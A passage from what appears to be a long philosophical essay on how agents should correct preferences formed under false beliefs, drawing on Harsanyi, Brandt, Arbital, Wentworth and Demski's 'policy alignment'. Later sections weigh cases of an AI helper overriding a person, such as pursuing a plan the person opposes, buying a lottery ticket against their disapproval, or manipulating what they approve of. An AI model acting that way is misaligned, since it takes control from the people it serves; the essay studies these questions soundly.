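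The argument also doesn't fully establish the correction view, because it gives a reason why the old ranking has lost its support but doesn't provide a new one. Hume stops longing for the fruit when he learns that it is bland, but he can't work out from that alone which other fruit to want.

### Keeping the utilities and replacing the probabilities

The simplest way to get a new ranking is to leave the agent's utilities as they were and put its new probabilities in place of the old ones:

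$$EU_{\text{corrected}}(\text{option}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P_{\text{new}}(\text{outcome, given the option}) \times U_{\text{old}}(\text{outcome})$$

The corrected ranking puts one option above another when this number is higher, so Fred takes box B if he knows the diamond is there. A hint can also reverse his ranking. If it lowers his probability that the diamond is in A to p, then A is worth p and B is worth 1 − p, so he prefers B if p is below a half.

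Fred's earlier confidence does not affect the result, because the old probabilities do not appear in the formula. Confident mistakes are therefore as easy to correct as tentative ones. This is not true when the agent uses its old view to judge how much it would lose by changing.

The same rule applies to the pie. Suppose the pleasure of eating it is worth 1, being ill is worth −10 and going without is worth 0. If the person thinks the chance of illness is 0.001, eating the pie has an expected value of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. When the person learns of the allergy and raises that estimate to 0.9, the expected value falls to 1 − 9 = −8. The pleasure counts for 1 in both calculations, as Heathwood would want, but going without now ranks above eating the pie, even if the craving is as strong as ever.

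Correction does not always reverse a ranking. If Fred likes box A for its own sake more than he wants the diamond, he would still prefer A knowing it is empty, so the rule leaves his ranking unchanged.

A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, proposes that a machine trying to help someone should rerun that person's decisions with its own model of the world in place of theirs. If a person is about to drink a glass of bleach, an accurate model of how they make decisions will predict that they drink it. But if the machine can separate the person's values from their beliefs, it can replace those beliefs with its own model and rerun the decision, and the result is water. The commenter admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so separating values from beliefs is a large assumption. The formula also depends on this assumption,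 since it treats U and P as separable.

The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Informed preferences are those a person would have if their beliefs were true, but nobody can be sure which beliefs are true. Harsanyi says that anyone working out another person's informed preferences has to use the best information they have, which may contain errors. Two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will therefore attribute different informed preferences to Ron. Likewise, an agent correcting its past preferences can use only its current beliefs.

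### Why handing over box A does not help

Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B although he picks A. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists Harsanyi and Railton among the closest academic forerunners of the idea. Yudkowsky imagines someone who knows where the diamond is and wants to be helpful, and he gives four ways of saying why that person should not simply hand Fred the box he asked for:

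- Fred was disappointed when he opened box A and would have been happier opening B.
- Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would be satisfied with having chosen B.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" and chose A only because he guessed that it was the one.
- Fred would have chosen B if he had known which box contained the diamond.

All of these are true of Fred, but they are different standards. Suppose somebody puts a convincing glass copy of the diamond in box A, and Fred goes home delighted and never finds out. He feels no disappointment or regret, but he did not get the diamond he wanted, and he would have chosen B if he had known. It is also easy to make someone satisfied afterwards by changing them. The commenter who wrote about the bleach gives heroin as an example. If he were addicted, he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want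 that prediction to count as a reason for giving him any.

What Fred wanted and what he would have chosen can differ as well. Suppose he came for the fun of guessing. If someone tells him where the diamond is, he has nothing left to guess and may choose neither box, but that doesn't mean he never wanted to play. The third formulation is the most reliable of the four because it refers directly to what Fred wanted. The others are usually good evidence of it.

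In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a more general reason for choosing the diamond over the happy customer. People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether other people are happy. They can act only on their estimates of these things, but they care about the things themselves. Someone might hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. They may never find out, and a forged letter saying so would not give them what they hoped for.

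Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that none of the pictures show, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. In another, a news photograph shows mass graves, and the person ranks it low. The rankings accurately record how good each world looked, but a system that treats them as a record of what the person values may wrongly conclude that the person prefers genocides to go unreported.

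If Wentworth is right, respecting an agent's values includes correcting their mistaken rankings. Fred wanted a diamond, so holding him to box A out of respect for his preferences puts his guess about where the diamond is ahead of his desire to get it.

By the same argument, values about things that do not exist are especially hard to handle. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be really happy, not just to seem happy. A helper who uses the person's old model will be wrong about the world, and one who uses a better model may have nothing to apply this value to. Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts carry over from one model to another. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees are a repeating pattern and that examining one tells you about others.

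The correction view is of limited use for checking whether an agent's values have been translated correctly into a new model. To find out what the agent would want if informed, someone has to apply its old utilities to outcomes described in the new model, which already requires a translation. That translation is trivial for Fred, but for the agent in the corridor it is the problem to be solved. The corridor agent's informed preference depends on whether its goal translates as "the right end" or "the fourth place". Each translation will agree with the informed preference derived from it, so this agreement is no evidence that the translation is correct.

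### Spread, muddle and distance

Even where both models describe the same things, some claims about what a person would want are much more speculative than others. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how speculative a claim is, which he calls ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the answer is, as when a person has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now, and how shaky the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the answer if it were explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

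The correction from box A to box B involves almost no spread or muddle and a very short distance. Yudkowsky also describes a muddled Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant if he found A empty. New probabilities alone would not resolve the muddle, because he has conflicting wishes about being corrected at all.

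In the most extreme case, Fred lives in a hunter-gatherer society and someone asks him how to design a benevolent artificial intelligence. To answer, he would need years of study and answers to moral questions he has never thought of, and different possible versions of him would give different designs. But he already has wishes that apply. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

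Yudkowsky infers that distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to do something much more than a warning against it. If a person's remote future self had an 80 percent chance of caring enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but a fairly good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake. Similarly, Williams says that a person can have a reason they don't know about, but only if the unknown fact bears closely and immediately on what they are doing. Otherwise it is better to say that they would have a reason if they knew.

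### Is correction paternalistic?

A serious objection to correcting rankings this way is that telling people they really want what they have just refused is a familiar excuse for pushing them around. This objection applies very differently when an agent revises its own past rankings than when one person revises another's.

When Fred learns where the diamond is and changes his mind about the boxes, nobody overrides him. He still wants the diamond, and he can open the box and look. Harsanyi points out that a person working out their own informed preferences has to use the same information they use to form their actual ones, so the two are the same at that moment. They can differ only when a person looks back at their own past preferences or when one person considers another's.

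There is much more room for error and abuse when one person judges what another would want if informed. Yudkowsky warns that in everyday life a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere with others for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, with recognised exceptions such as parents and children. In an Arbital example well within this limit, a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator contains only lemonade, and it is reasonable to bring the lemonade.

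Knowing what someone would want if informed also leaves open what to do about it. Yudkowsky's options for helping Fred include telling him to ask for B, opening both boxes, handing him B, destroying A with a flamethrower, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make the mistake so that he learns to be careful. All are compatible with the view that Fred would prefer B if informed, but some are far more respectful than others. Harsanyi thinks coercing people to stop them from harming themselves is justified only if the harm would be utterly intolerable or would seriously damage innocent bystanders, but that people are generally free to withhold help. On this view, someone may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink but has no right to use force to stop him drinking.

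A claim about someone's informed preferences also has to start from that person's own aims. Harsanyi imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer can sensibly tell Peter that he has misjudged his abilities or job prospects, but telling him that mathematics is the nobler subject doesn't correct him if he doesn't want to choose his career on that basis. Williams makes a similar point about Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family wants to override his values, and better information about the army would not help their case.

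The adviser who told Fred that a better-informed Fred would give his diamonds away must therefore name the false belief that made Fred keep them, so that Fred can check it. Shemmer proposes a similar condition for an informed self's advice: someone the actual person has good reason to trust must be able, at least in principle, to see why the advice is justified. He considers advice that fails this test an imposition. His condition is a weaker safeguard than Yudkowsky's because it does not require the person to agree.

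An agent revising its own past may eventually need such safeguards too. The earlier Fred would agree at once with a single correction, that he should have taken B, but after a hundred changes of world model, an agent's original self may be unable to follow its corrected preferences even with patient explanation. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise his future selves once they had rejected most of what his people believe. If he would not, their claim to know what he really wanted is more like a stranger's than like Fred reconsidering his own choice.

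## The case for going back to the values held before the error

Keeping an agent's old utilities and updating its probabilities works for Fred because he was wrong only about where the diamond was. He wanted a diamond all along, and diamonds exist. But an agent can also form new values based on a false belief, and then its old utilities contain the mistake too.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of people who care about warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. They come to believe that heat is a fluid called caloric, and they develop a moral theory in which caloric makes heat good. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles and that caloric does not exist.

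New probabilities are no help to these people. Their theory equates the utility of an outcome with the amount of caloric in it, and they are now certain that every outcome contains none:

$$EU(\text{any option}) = \sum_{\text{outcomes}} P_{\text{new}}(\text{outcome, given the option}) \times 0 = 0$$

A heated house therefore ranks equally with a freezing one, even though they still shiver in the freezing house and would much rather be in the heated one.

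### Warmth without caloric

Before introducing caloric, the essay considers people who love warmth but have no theory of it. When they learn that heat consists of moving particles, they might be horrified that the universe contains no real heat. Arbital recommends that they feel about the moving particles as they felt about heat. This is the same step as the diamond machine's utility rebinding, and Arbital treats it as a default that other considerations can override. People who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it once they know what heat is, just as a new theory of astronomy must still predict that the Sun rises in the morning.

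According to Arbital, physics has shown that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe, but no experiment could establish that only basic ingredients are worth caring about. Someone who objects that physics has shown there is no such thing as heat is treating that value judgement as part of the physical finding.

The caloric case is harder because people have both a feeling about warmth and a theory that heat is a fluid. They could give up caring about warmth. They could keep the theory and look for the nearest real thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Or they could drop the theory, go back to the feeling they had before it, and attach that feeling to the motion of particles.

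Going back is clearly the best choice here. People who took up the caloric theory because they loved a warm fire would gain nothing by devoting themselves to electric currents. Arbital describes the theory as a garden path of bad reasoning, and going back as retracing one's steps. Going back is easy in this case because people can still feel the warmth of a fire, so they don't have to remember what they valued before they heard of caloric.

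The feeling does not always settle what to value next. In an example from Arbital, people count the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth, then learn from physics that the two are different. They might decide that there are two valuable kinds of warmth, or start to feel differently about one of them.

### Divine command and private property

A believer in divine command theory holds that an act is right because God wants it. If they stop believing in God, they have the same three options. They can despair that anything is right or wrong, find whatever most resembles a god and treat its wishes as the standard, or go back to the feelings about right and wrong that they had apart from the theory and work out what those feelings require in a world without God. Arbital argues that a person in this confused state might reasonably rank going back first, finding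 a substitute for God second, and despair last.

An agent can go back to its earlier values only if it had some before the error. Arbital describes hypothetical aliens who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are therefore right. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier values to return to. They might accept commands from a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. A person raised in a faith from infancy is somewhere between these aliens and the believers in caloric. Such a person learned the faith but may not remember having any moral feelings without it.

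Arbital treats Alice differently. She believes that private property should exist and change hands only by consent. She already had ordinary ideas about owning things and deserving rewards for effort, and her libertarian parents told her, truthfully, that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. She never thought that objects carry tiny labels naming their owners. Then she realizes that property is made of atoms, and that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. She wonders whether anyone can own an atom.

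Alice could give up on ownership, drop her theory and start again from her feelings about what people deserve, or say that people can own atoms and that the ones she owns change as she breathes. According to Arbital, it is far from obvious that she should prefer to start again. As far as she can tell, her theory did not depend on a factual mistake, and it needs little change to fit a world of atoms. Divine command theory needs much more, because the god it depends on turns out not to exist. Alice's feelings about ownership also developed alongside her theory, so starting again from them would not free her from its influence.

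One of Arbital's two reasons for sparing Alice's theory can hold without the other. Suppose her parents had invented the figures about Germany. The theory would fit a world of atoms just as well as before, but a factual mistake would have helped produce it. Alice can keep the theory if what matters is how far it must be stretched to fit that world, but she should go back if what matters is whether it came from a mistake.

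### Which theories to keep

Arbital leaves open how a very capable AI should treat a person's moral theories when working out what that person would want if informed, but it describes three possible rules. The AI could keep every theory that carries over without an enormous stretch. It could distrust theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, even if they would be easy to carry over. Or it could ignore theories and start from feelings alone.

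If most moral theories were kept, people would recognise the result. Apart from clear corrections of error, Alice's values should look as normal to her afterwards as possible. She would also be unlikely to feel helped by an adviser who discarded a principle she cherished when she had made no factual mistake. The objection is that people are very bad at constructing moral theories. According to Arbital, the great majority of the moral theories people hold today are incoherent, evil or both, and people may choose a principle mostly for how strongly it supports a group they favour. An AI that tried to honour all of these theories might end up with a confused mix of claims about who is going to Hell.

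Starting from feelings alone would avoid the jumble, but it could lose a great deal, including convictions no one is born with, like the belief that all thinking beings should have rights. Arbital points out that people may have reached such convictions through factual mistakes, such as the belief that God created all human souls equal, and that Christian theology seems to have helped produce opposition to slavery. If an AI discarded everything people had reasoned their way to and combined their raw feelings with true facts, the result might be selfish and rather angry.

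Distrusting fragile reasoning seems like a sensible compromise, since it could remove slogans chosen out of loyalty and leave Alice's theory alone, but its results depend heavily on what counts as fragile. An argument from the creation of souls to the wrongness of slavery looks fragile to anyone who doubts that souls exist, and an elaborate defence of slavery with no theology in it might look sturdier to them.

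Arbital also considers choosing between the rules only after seeing their results. Nobody can currently calculate what each rule would produce, so one person might look at the results and reject whichever rule led to something horrifying. But the essay notes that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future in which people thought so little of a glorious death in battle, and would then have chosen the rule that people today consider wrong.

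Starting from feelings alone could endanger anti-slavery convictions, which is a strong objection to it. The same danger is a much weaker reason to keep whole theories, because people can still think slavery is wrong without believing that God created all souls equal, provided that something else now supports the conviction.

### Consistency does not decide

Arbital admits that all of these responses are reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who adopts one does not want to change its resulting values. Consistency therefore can't single out one response. Someone who has erased every feeling about warmth doesn't want those feelings back, and someone who values the motion of particles wants to keep valuing it. The same is true of a former believer who permanently mourns the absence of God, one who has settled on a substitute for God, and one who has gone back to earlier feelings.

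A person who is still confused therefore can't use consistency to choose. Arbital appeals to what seems sensible to that person before they have adopted any theory. It suggests they find this out by imagining that they had always known the truth and that nobody had ever told them to be upset about it. Someone who grew up loving warm fires and knowing about particles would presumably value heat and never think about electricity.

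Going back restores the values the agent held before the mistake, whereas in this thought experiment those values develop again without the mistake. The difference is small for warmth, but it could be enormous for opposition to slavery, because nobody knows which moral ideas people would have developed without Christian theology.

Arbital suggests that people are partly protected by being unable to rewrite their own emotions. Someone who has decided that warmth is worthless will still enjoy a fire, and so may change their mind. An agent that can edit its own values lacks this protection, because once it deletes a feeling, it will have no reason to want it back. This is an argument for editing values much more cautiously than beliefs.

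### How a value began and what supports it now

A mistake can cause a value without continuing to support it. Philosophers already accept this about beliefs. Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, points out that a belief may begin in prejudice and later gain good evidence, and that the person can then keep it because of that evidence. Shope thinks something similar can happen to desires.

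The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but come to operate independently of them, much as a tree no longer draws nourishment from its seed. He wrote of an adult motive's tie to its origins that "whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." A musician may first master an instrument because someone insulted their playing, and years after the insults have stopped, love the instrument more than anything else. A student may take up a subject to please their parents and stay absorbed in it for life, like Harsanyi's engineering student who came to love mathematics.

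These examples are anecdotes, but Allport also cites experiments on rats. In one, rats that had learned a long and difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. In another, a researcher put an irritant on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, they were still doing this far more than usual, although no irritation was visible under a microscope.

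The experiments support the claim that behaviour can outlast its cause, but they don't show that the surviving behaviour benefits the animal. Rats that keep scratching healthy ears gain nothing from it. Allport's human examples include a miser who learned thrift when he was in real need and kept hoarding after the need had passed, and phobias that began with a single shock. So a value's independence from its origin removes one reason to give it up, but isn't itself a reason to keep it.

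### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed judging desires by how they respond to the facts now. His procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, confronts desires with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time" (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*). Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it, and irrational if it could not survive.

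The procedure needs no therapist, despite its name. Brandt excludes rewards, punishments, praise or blame, the prestige of an adviser, and artificial relaxation, because he wants only facts and logic to influence the desire. He also applies the test to intrinsic desires, which would persist even if the person stopped thinking about the likely consequences. Fred wanted box A only as a means, so his desire for it is not intrinsic.

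The relevant facts can include how the desire arose. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes four origins that Brandt thinks can make a desire mistaken. One is a false belief. For example, someone might want to become a stockbroker because they think their parents want them to have lifelong financial security, then discover that their parents care more about their happiness. Another is advertising or cultural bias, which might put someone off a low-prestige job they would enjoy. A desire can also come from an atypical experience, as when someone bitten by one dog comes to fear all dogs, or from severe deprivation in childhood.

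Going back would remove the stockbroker's ambition because of its origin, whereas Brandt's test requires the stockbroker to think about that origin first and see whether the ambition survives. Piper doubts that such thinking does much to change desires. Someone who craves wealth because they grew up poor may reflect on their childhood and want wealth even more, out of pride in how far they have come.

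Brandt saw that a test based on origins could easily go too far. In a passage that Piper quotes in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt considers calling a response irrational if reminders of how a person learned it could conceivably weaken it. Almost every learned liking would then be irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. Going back to earlier values is less sweeping because it applies only to values that came from false beliefs. But it could still go too far, because children believe many false things. An adult may love Christmas Eve partly because they once lay awake listening for Father Christmas, and it would be absurd to tell them to stop enjoying it.

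### Thirty years at the cello

Suppose Clara is nine when her uncle tells her that her late grandmother was a professional cellist. Clara has no particular interest in music, but she wants to be like her grandmother, so she takes up the cello. Thirty years later she plays every evening. Then she learns from some old letters that her grandmother never played the cello. Her uncle had confused her grandmother with somebody else.

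The table gives invented values for an hour of playing, compared with the best other use of the hour.

| | Clara at nine | Clara at thirty-nine |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of playing | 1 | 6 |
| Following her grandmother | 3 | 3 |
| Playing, while she believes the story | 4 | 9 |
| Playing, once she knows the truth | 1 | 6 |
| Best other use of the hour | 2 | 2 |

If Clara had learned the truth at nine, the value she put on playing would have fallen from 4 to 1 and she would have stopped. She would also have stopped if she had gone back to her earlier values, since before her uncle's story she would rather have done something else. When she learns the truth at thirty-nine, she loses the 3 she attached to following her grandmother, but she still enjoys the cello far more than anything else she might do. She can remind herself of the letters every evening for a month and still look forward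 to playing, so her love of the cello passes Brandt's test. But if she went back to the values she held before the mistake, she would sell the instrument.

Going back gives the wrong answer here. The false story led Clara to the cello, but her enjoyment no longer depends on that story. Restoring the tastes she had at nine would take away something she loves without correcting any current mistake.

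A defender of going back could reply that Arbital uses it to remove theories, not feelings. Clara has a feeling about cellos rather than a theory, so she can carry on playing if going back means dropping mistaken theories and keeping whatever feelings the person now has. That rule is better, but it doesn't restore the values held before the error, because the error helped to produce her feeling. It also keeps feelings that the person would be better off without.

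Some of those feelings pass Brandt's test too. In Piper's example, children who associate play with their parents' disapproval or punishment may become joyless adults averse to relaxation and humour. Brandt would consider this aversion irrational, because it comes from generalizing a connection between play and punishment that was an accident of one childhood. But if a person learned the aversion so early and so thoroughly that no reminder weakens it, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Going back to the earlier values handles this case better, since the child presumably liked to play before the punishments began.

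Brandt knew that his definition had this consequence and accepted it. Sennett considers it a serious mistake, because a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to keep eating, as would an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Sennett also reports the philosopher Norman Daniels's proposal to use more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. That might remove the aversion to play, but somebody would first have to know that the aversion was mistaken, which is what the test was supposed to show.

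Sennett also questions what a desire's survival shows, because drugs and conditioning can change desires too. If information changes a desire, that doesn't prove the desire was based on information. He suggests there may be a third category of desires, which are neither rational nor irrational because facts don't affect them. The aversion to play would belong there if no reminder weakened it, and Clara's love of the cello might too.

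Clara is glad to love the cello, whereas the joyless adult may well wish they could enjoy a day off. This is a more promising way to distinguish them than the origins or stubbornness of their feelings, which do not separate the two cases. But it is only a partial answer, because a mistake can also shape what people are glad to feel. Someone who learned contempt for unbelievers from a religion they have since left may still be proud of that contempt.

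### Incense for ghosts

In a follow-up to Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, Demski considers the person who wants ghosts to be happy. The example seems harmless, he says, because if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy. He then imagines a case where the belief matters more, in which you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you explain why honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives are important by appealing to what the ghosts would think. Someone who wants to help you could still do so, as long as they can work out how your values would change if you learned the truth.

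In Demski's hardest version, you don't trust that change. You expect to settle on new beliefs and a new way to live, but today you have no confidence that they would be good. Demski describes three possible reactions. You could drop the ghost explanations but keep the values, and still think lying is bad. You could drop every value you had explained by ghosts, which would leave you with physical pleasure, beauty and some dancing, but not much concern for truth or family. Or you could try to separate what you would have come to value anyway from what the belief in ghosts had distorted.

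The crudest way of going back is to drop every value that was explained by ghosts, which can destroy a great deal when the false belief has spread through a whole morality. Separating the values one by one is far more sensible but much harder, and Demski thinks a person would need philosophical help to do it.

One commenter thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts. People who stop believing in ghosts will still protect their families. The commenter grants that someone could invent a mind in which most values depend on one thing it will stop believing in as it learns, but is not very worried by this.

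Studies of people who leave their religion lend this some support. *'Residue effect'* (Gayman, 2021) describes research by Philip Schwadel, who used a four-wave study of young Americans and found that people who had left religion still held values very similar to those of people who had stayed. *Religious residue*, by Van Tongeren and colleagues, reports signs of the same persistence in national samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong.

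It is harder to say why the values persist. They may have become independent of the faith, as Allport would expect, or they may never have depended on it. Emma Young notes in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that people who leave religion often keep volunteering, but that plenty of non-religious people volunteer too. Being a volunteer may be an important part of someone's identity whether or not they are religious.

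A second commenter on Demski's post raises the same uncertainty about a much smaller practice, lighting incense for the ghosts. The person may also light it because it is the custom, or because they like incense. This casts doubt on the seemingly obvious conclusion that, if there are no ghosts, a helper should not light any on the person's behalf.

The commenter goes too far in adding that, since there are no ghosts, the behaviour must have some other explanation. A false belief in ghosts could explain it completely, just as a false belief about gin explains why Williams's man drinks petrol. Still, people often have several reasons for what they do. Let p be the person's probability that the ghosts exist, g the value of pleasing them if they do, c the value of keeping up the custom, s the value of the smell, and k the cost of the incense. Then

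$$\text{value of lighting incense} = p\,g + c + s - k$$

Suppose that g is 5 and each of the others is 1. At p = 0.9, lighting incense is worth 4.5 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 5.5. When p falls to 0, it is still worth 1, so the person should carry on, though with less enthusiasm. If the neighbours also stop believing and the custom dies out, c falls to 0 and the smell only just makes up for the cost.

Going back would mean ignoring this calculation. If the person first lit incense only because they believed in a ghost, and later came to like the smell, they would have to give up the incense when they stopped believing in the ghost.

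## The case for judging by the old beliefs and the old values together

Correcting a ranking, or going back to earlier values, requires separating what an agent believed from what it valued. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski argues against making that separation when one agent helps another. He finds it intuitive that a helper should look past a person's short-sightedness and similar failings, but he doesn't think the helper should also discard the person's beliefs and pursue the utilities alone. In his view, the helper should do what the person would want it to do, which depends on the beliefs and the utilities together.

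Suppose a robot is helping a perfectly rational person with probabilities $P_H$ and utilities $U_H$. The robot is in a state e, which covers everything it has observed and concluded, and it can take any of several actions a. Demski writes what the person would like it to do as

$$R(e) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P_H\big(s \mid R(e) = a\big)\, U_H(s)$$

In words, the robot should take the action with the highest expected utility, calculated from the person's utilities and the person's beliefs about how likely each complete state of the world, s, would be if the robot took that action in state e. A value learner, Demski's name for the usual kind of helper, makes the same calculation but uses its own probabilities instead of the person's.

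The robot can't directly observe a person's probabilities and utilities, so Demski uses "policy alignment" for any attempt to approximate this formula. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. He likes this approach partly because the robot doesn't have to work out where the person's beliefs end and their values begin. According to a result by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, choices alone cannot fully reveal that boundary.

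This is a much stronger demand than belief-relative reproduction, which used Fred's old beliefs only to interpret his record.

### A plan with no time to discuss it

Demski's main example here is a helper and a person who disagree strongly about a plan. The helper thinks it will probably do a lot of good, and the person thinks it will probably do a lot of harm. The helper must decide before they have time to test who is right.

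Suppose success is worth 10 to the person and disaster is worth −100. The helper gives disaster a probability of 0.01, so it values the plan at 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. The person gives disaster a probability of 0.5, so they value the plan at 5 − 50 = −45. They agree on how good each outcome would be. A value learner goes ahead with the plan anyway, whereas a policy-aligned helper holds back.

Demski thinks holding back is right. He concedes that it would be odd for things to get this far, because people want a say in big decisions about their future, and a value learner that knew this would probably have set up safeguards. He also concedes that a policy-aligned helper needs its own beliefs to estimate what the person thinks. It can therefore go wrong by misunderstanding the person, but it won't knowingly overrule them.

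The example shows that a helper with exactly the right utilities can still do something the person strongly opposes, but not that the person is right about the plan. If the helper is right, holding back loses something worth 8.9. Demski's verdict is appealing mainly because we can easily imagine being the person, who can't tell a well-informed helper from a deluded one.

### Judging from an earlier standpoint

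Demski compares his proposal with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy using its initial probabilities and keeps to it whatever it later learns. The theory is meant for situations where an agent could predict that it will dislike its later self's decisions.

A standard example is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $10. On heads, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = $495. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $10, so an agent that goes by its latest knowledge refuses. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the policy that was best given its beliefs before the toss.

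Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi. The helper has a million digits in memory, and the person knows at most a hundred. If Omega bets on a digit that only the helper knows, the bet is still a toss-up to the person, who therefore wants the helper to pay, but a value learner refuses. Starting with too little knowledge is also risky. A helper whose original probabilities contained no information about our world might bargain with beings in an alien universe that it considered more likely than ours. Demski concludes that the helper should judge by the person's own probabilities.

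Demski admits that none of this will persuade anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. For them he gives the example of a box that contains $1,000 if Omega expects the helper to take only half the money, and $10 otherwise. A value learner that already knows the contents takes everything and gets $10, while a helper that judged by the person's uncertainty might take half and get $500. Demski doesn't fully accept updateless decision theory himself, and he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts that theory.

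The analogy also helps with false beliefs in cases without predictors. One worry about policy alignment is that human beliefs are often poor. Demski replies that an updateless agent usually acts as if it had learned from its evidence, because its original probabilities already cover what that evidence would mean. A helper that uses a person's probabilities would likewise usually act as if it had learned from the evidence.

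Suppose Fred's helper looks in the boxes and concludes that the diamond is in B. Fred still gives A a probability of 0.8, and if someone asks him which box he wants, he says A. But the formula concerns what a helper in that state should do. Let r be the probability, in Fred's opinion, that the helper reports the right box after looking. If it hands him B whenever it thinks it has seen the diamond there, he gets the diamond in this way with probability 0.2r. If it hands him A in spite of what it saw, the probability is 0.8(1 − r). He does better with B when

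$$0.2r > 0.8(1 - r), \quad \text{that is, when } r > 0.8$$

So Fred wants B from any helper he considers more than 80 percent reliable, even though he hasn't changed his mind about the boxes. His old beliefs and old values together give the same answer as correcting his preference. If he were 99 percent sure of A, he would have to consider the helper more than 99 percent reliable, which is reasonable if he has good grounds for his confidence but unfortunate otherwise.

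### The lottery ticket

The main objection in the comments on Demski's post is that a helper that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if the person doesn't know that it knows and would disapprove. Explaining would be better, but the helper might not be able to, because its knowledge comes from an enormously complex simulation.

Demski replies that this depends on whether the person trusts the helper's beliefs about lotteries. If they think those beliefs are well calibrated, so that the helper is right about nine times in ten when it is 90 percent sure, they will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the helper will buy. If they have reason to think the helper is deluded about lotteries, they have no reason to want the ticket. A person could object to buying ticket 4417093, which looks no better to them than any other, and still approve of buying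 whichever ticket a reliable helper picks.

The lottery case requires very little trust in the helper. If the ticket costs $2 and the prize is $10 million, someone who cares only about average winnings should want the helper to buy if it has more than a one in five million chance of being right. For the disputed plan, the person would have to believe the probability of disaster was below one in eleven. The lottery is a persuasive objection partly because a wrong guess loses only $2.

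That still leaves the person who doesn't trust the helper at all. The commenter says he would call the problem solved if a helper somehow had the true utilities and probabilities, even if it couldn't justify itself to anyone. Demski answers that people would have no reason to trust such a helper and might reasonably want to shut it down as overconfident. He wants a good argument for trusting the helper.

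The commenter seems right that a winning ticket is good for someone who wants money, whatever they believed when the helper bought it. But Demski is right that a person deciding whether to let a helper act can't take into account that the helper's beliefs are true if they have no way of knowing it. Their objection is to relying on the helper, and it isn't evidence of how much they would like to win.

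Demski admits that people may also be mistaken about which planning methods deserve trust. The commenter adds that if a helper can change what the person approves of by explaining a plan, it is aligned with something it can manipulate. So although policy alignment can work around a false belief about boxes, a false belief about whom to trust still directly affects the helper's decisions.

Another commenter suggests a compromise in which the helper pursues the person's utilities using its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what the person would approve. Demski later quoted this comment as an example of resistance to his proposal. By then he thought he had framed the proposal badly, by writing about beliefs when the deeper issue was concepts. He thinks it nearly obvious that a helper should start from human concepts and improve them in ways that people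 endorse.

The compromise works well for Fred because his helper can tell him what it saw and ask which box he wants now. But it gives no guidance when there is no time to ask, and that is when Demski's disputed plan causes trouble.

### When the person is an earlier self

Demski's formula also applies to a single agent if we treat the agent before its world model changed as the person and the same agent afterwards as the helper. The later self then uses the earlier self's probabilities and utilities to do what the earlier self would have wanted it to do in its present state. This makes the comparison with updateless decision theory exact, because that theory is about an agent and its own later self.

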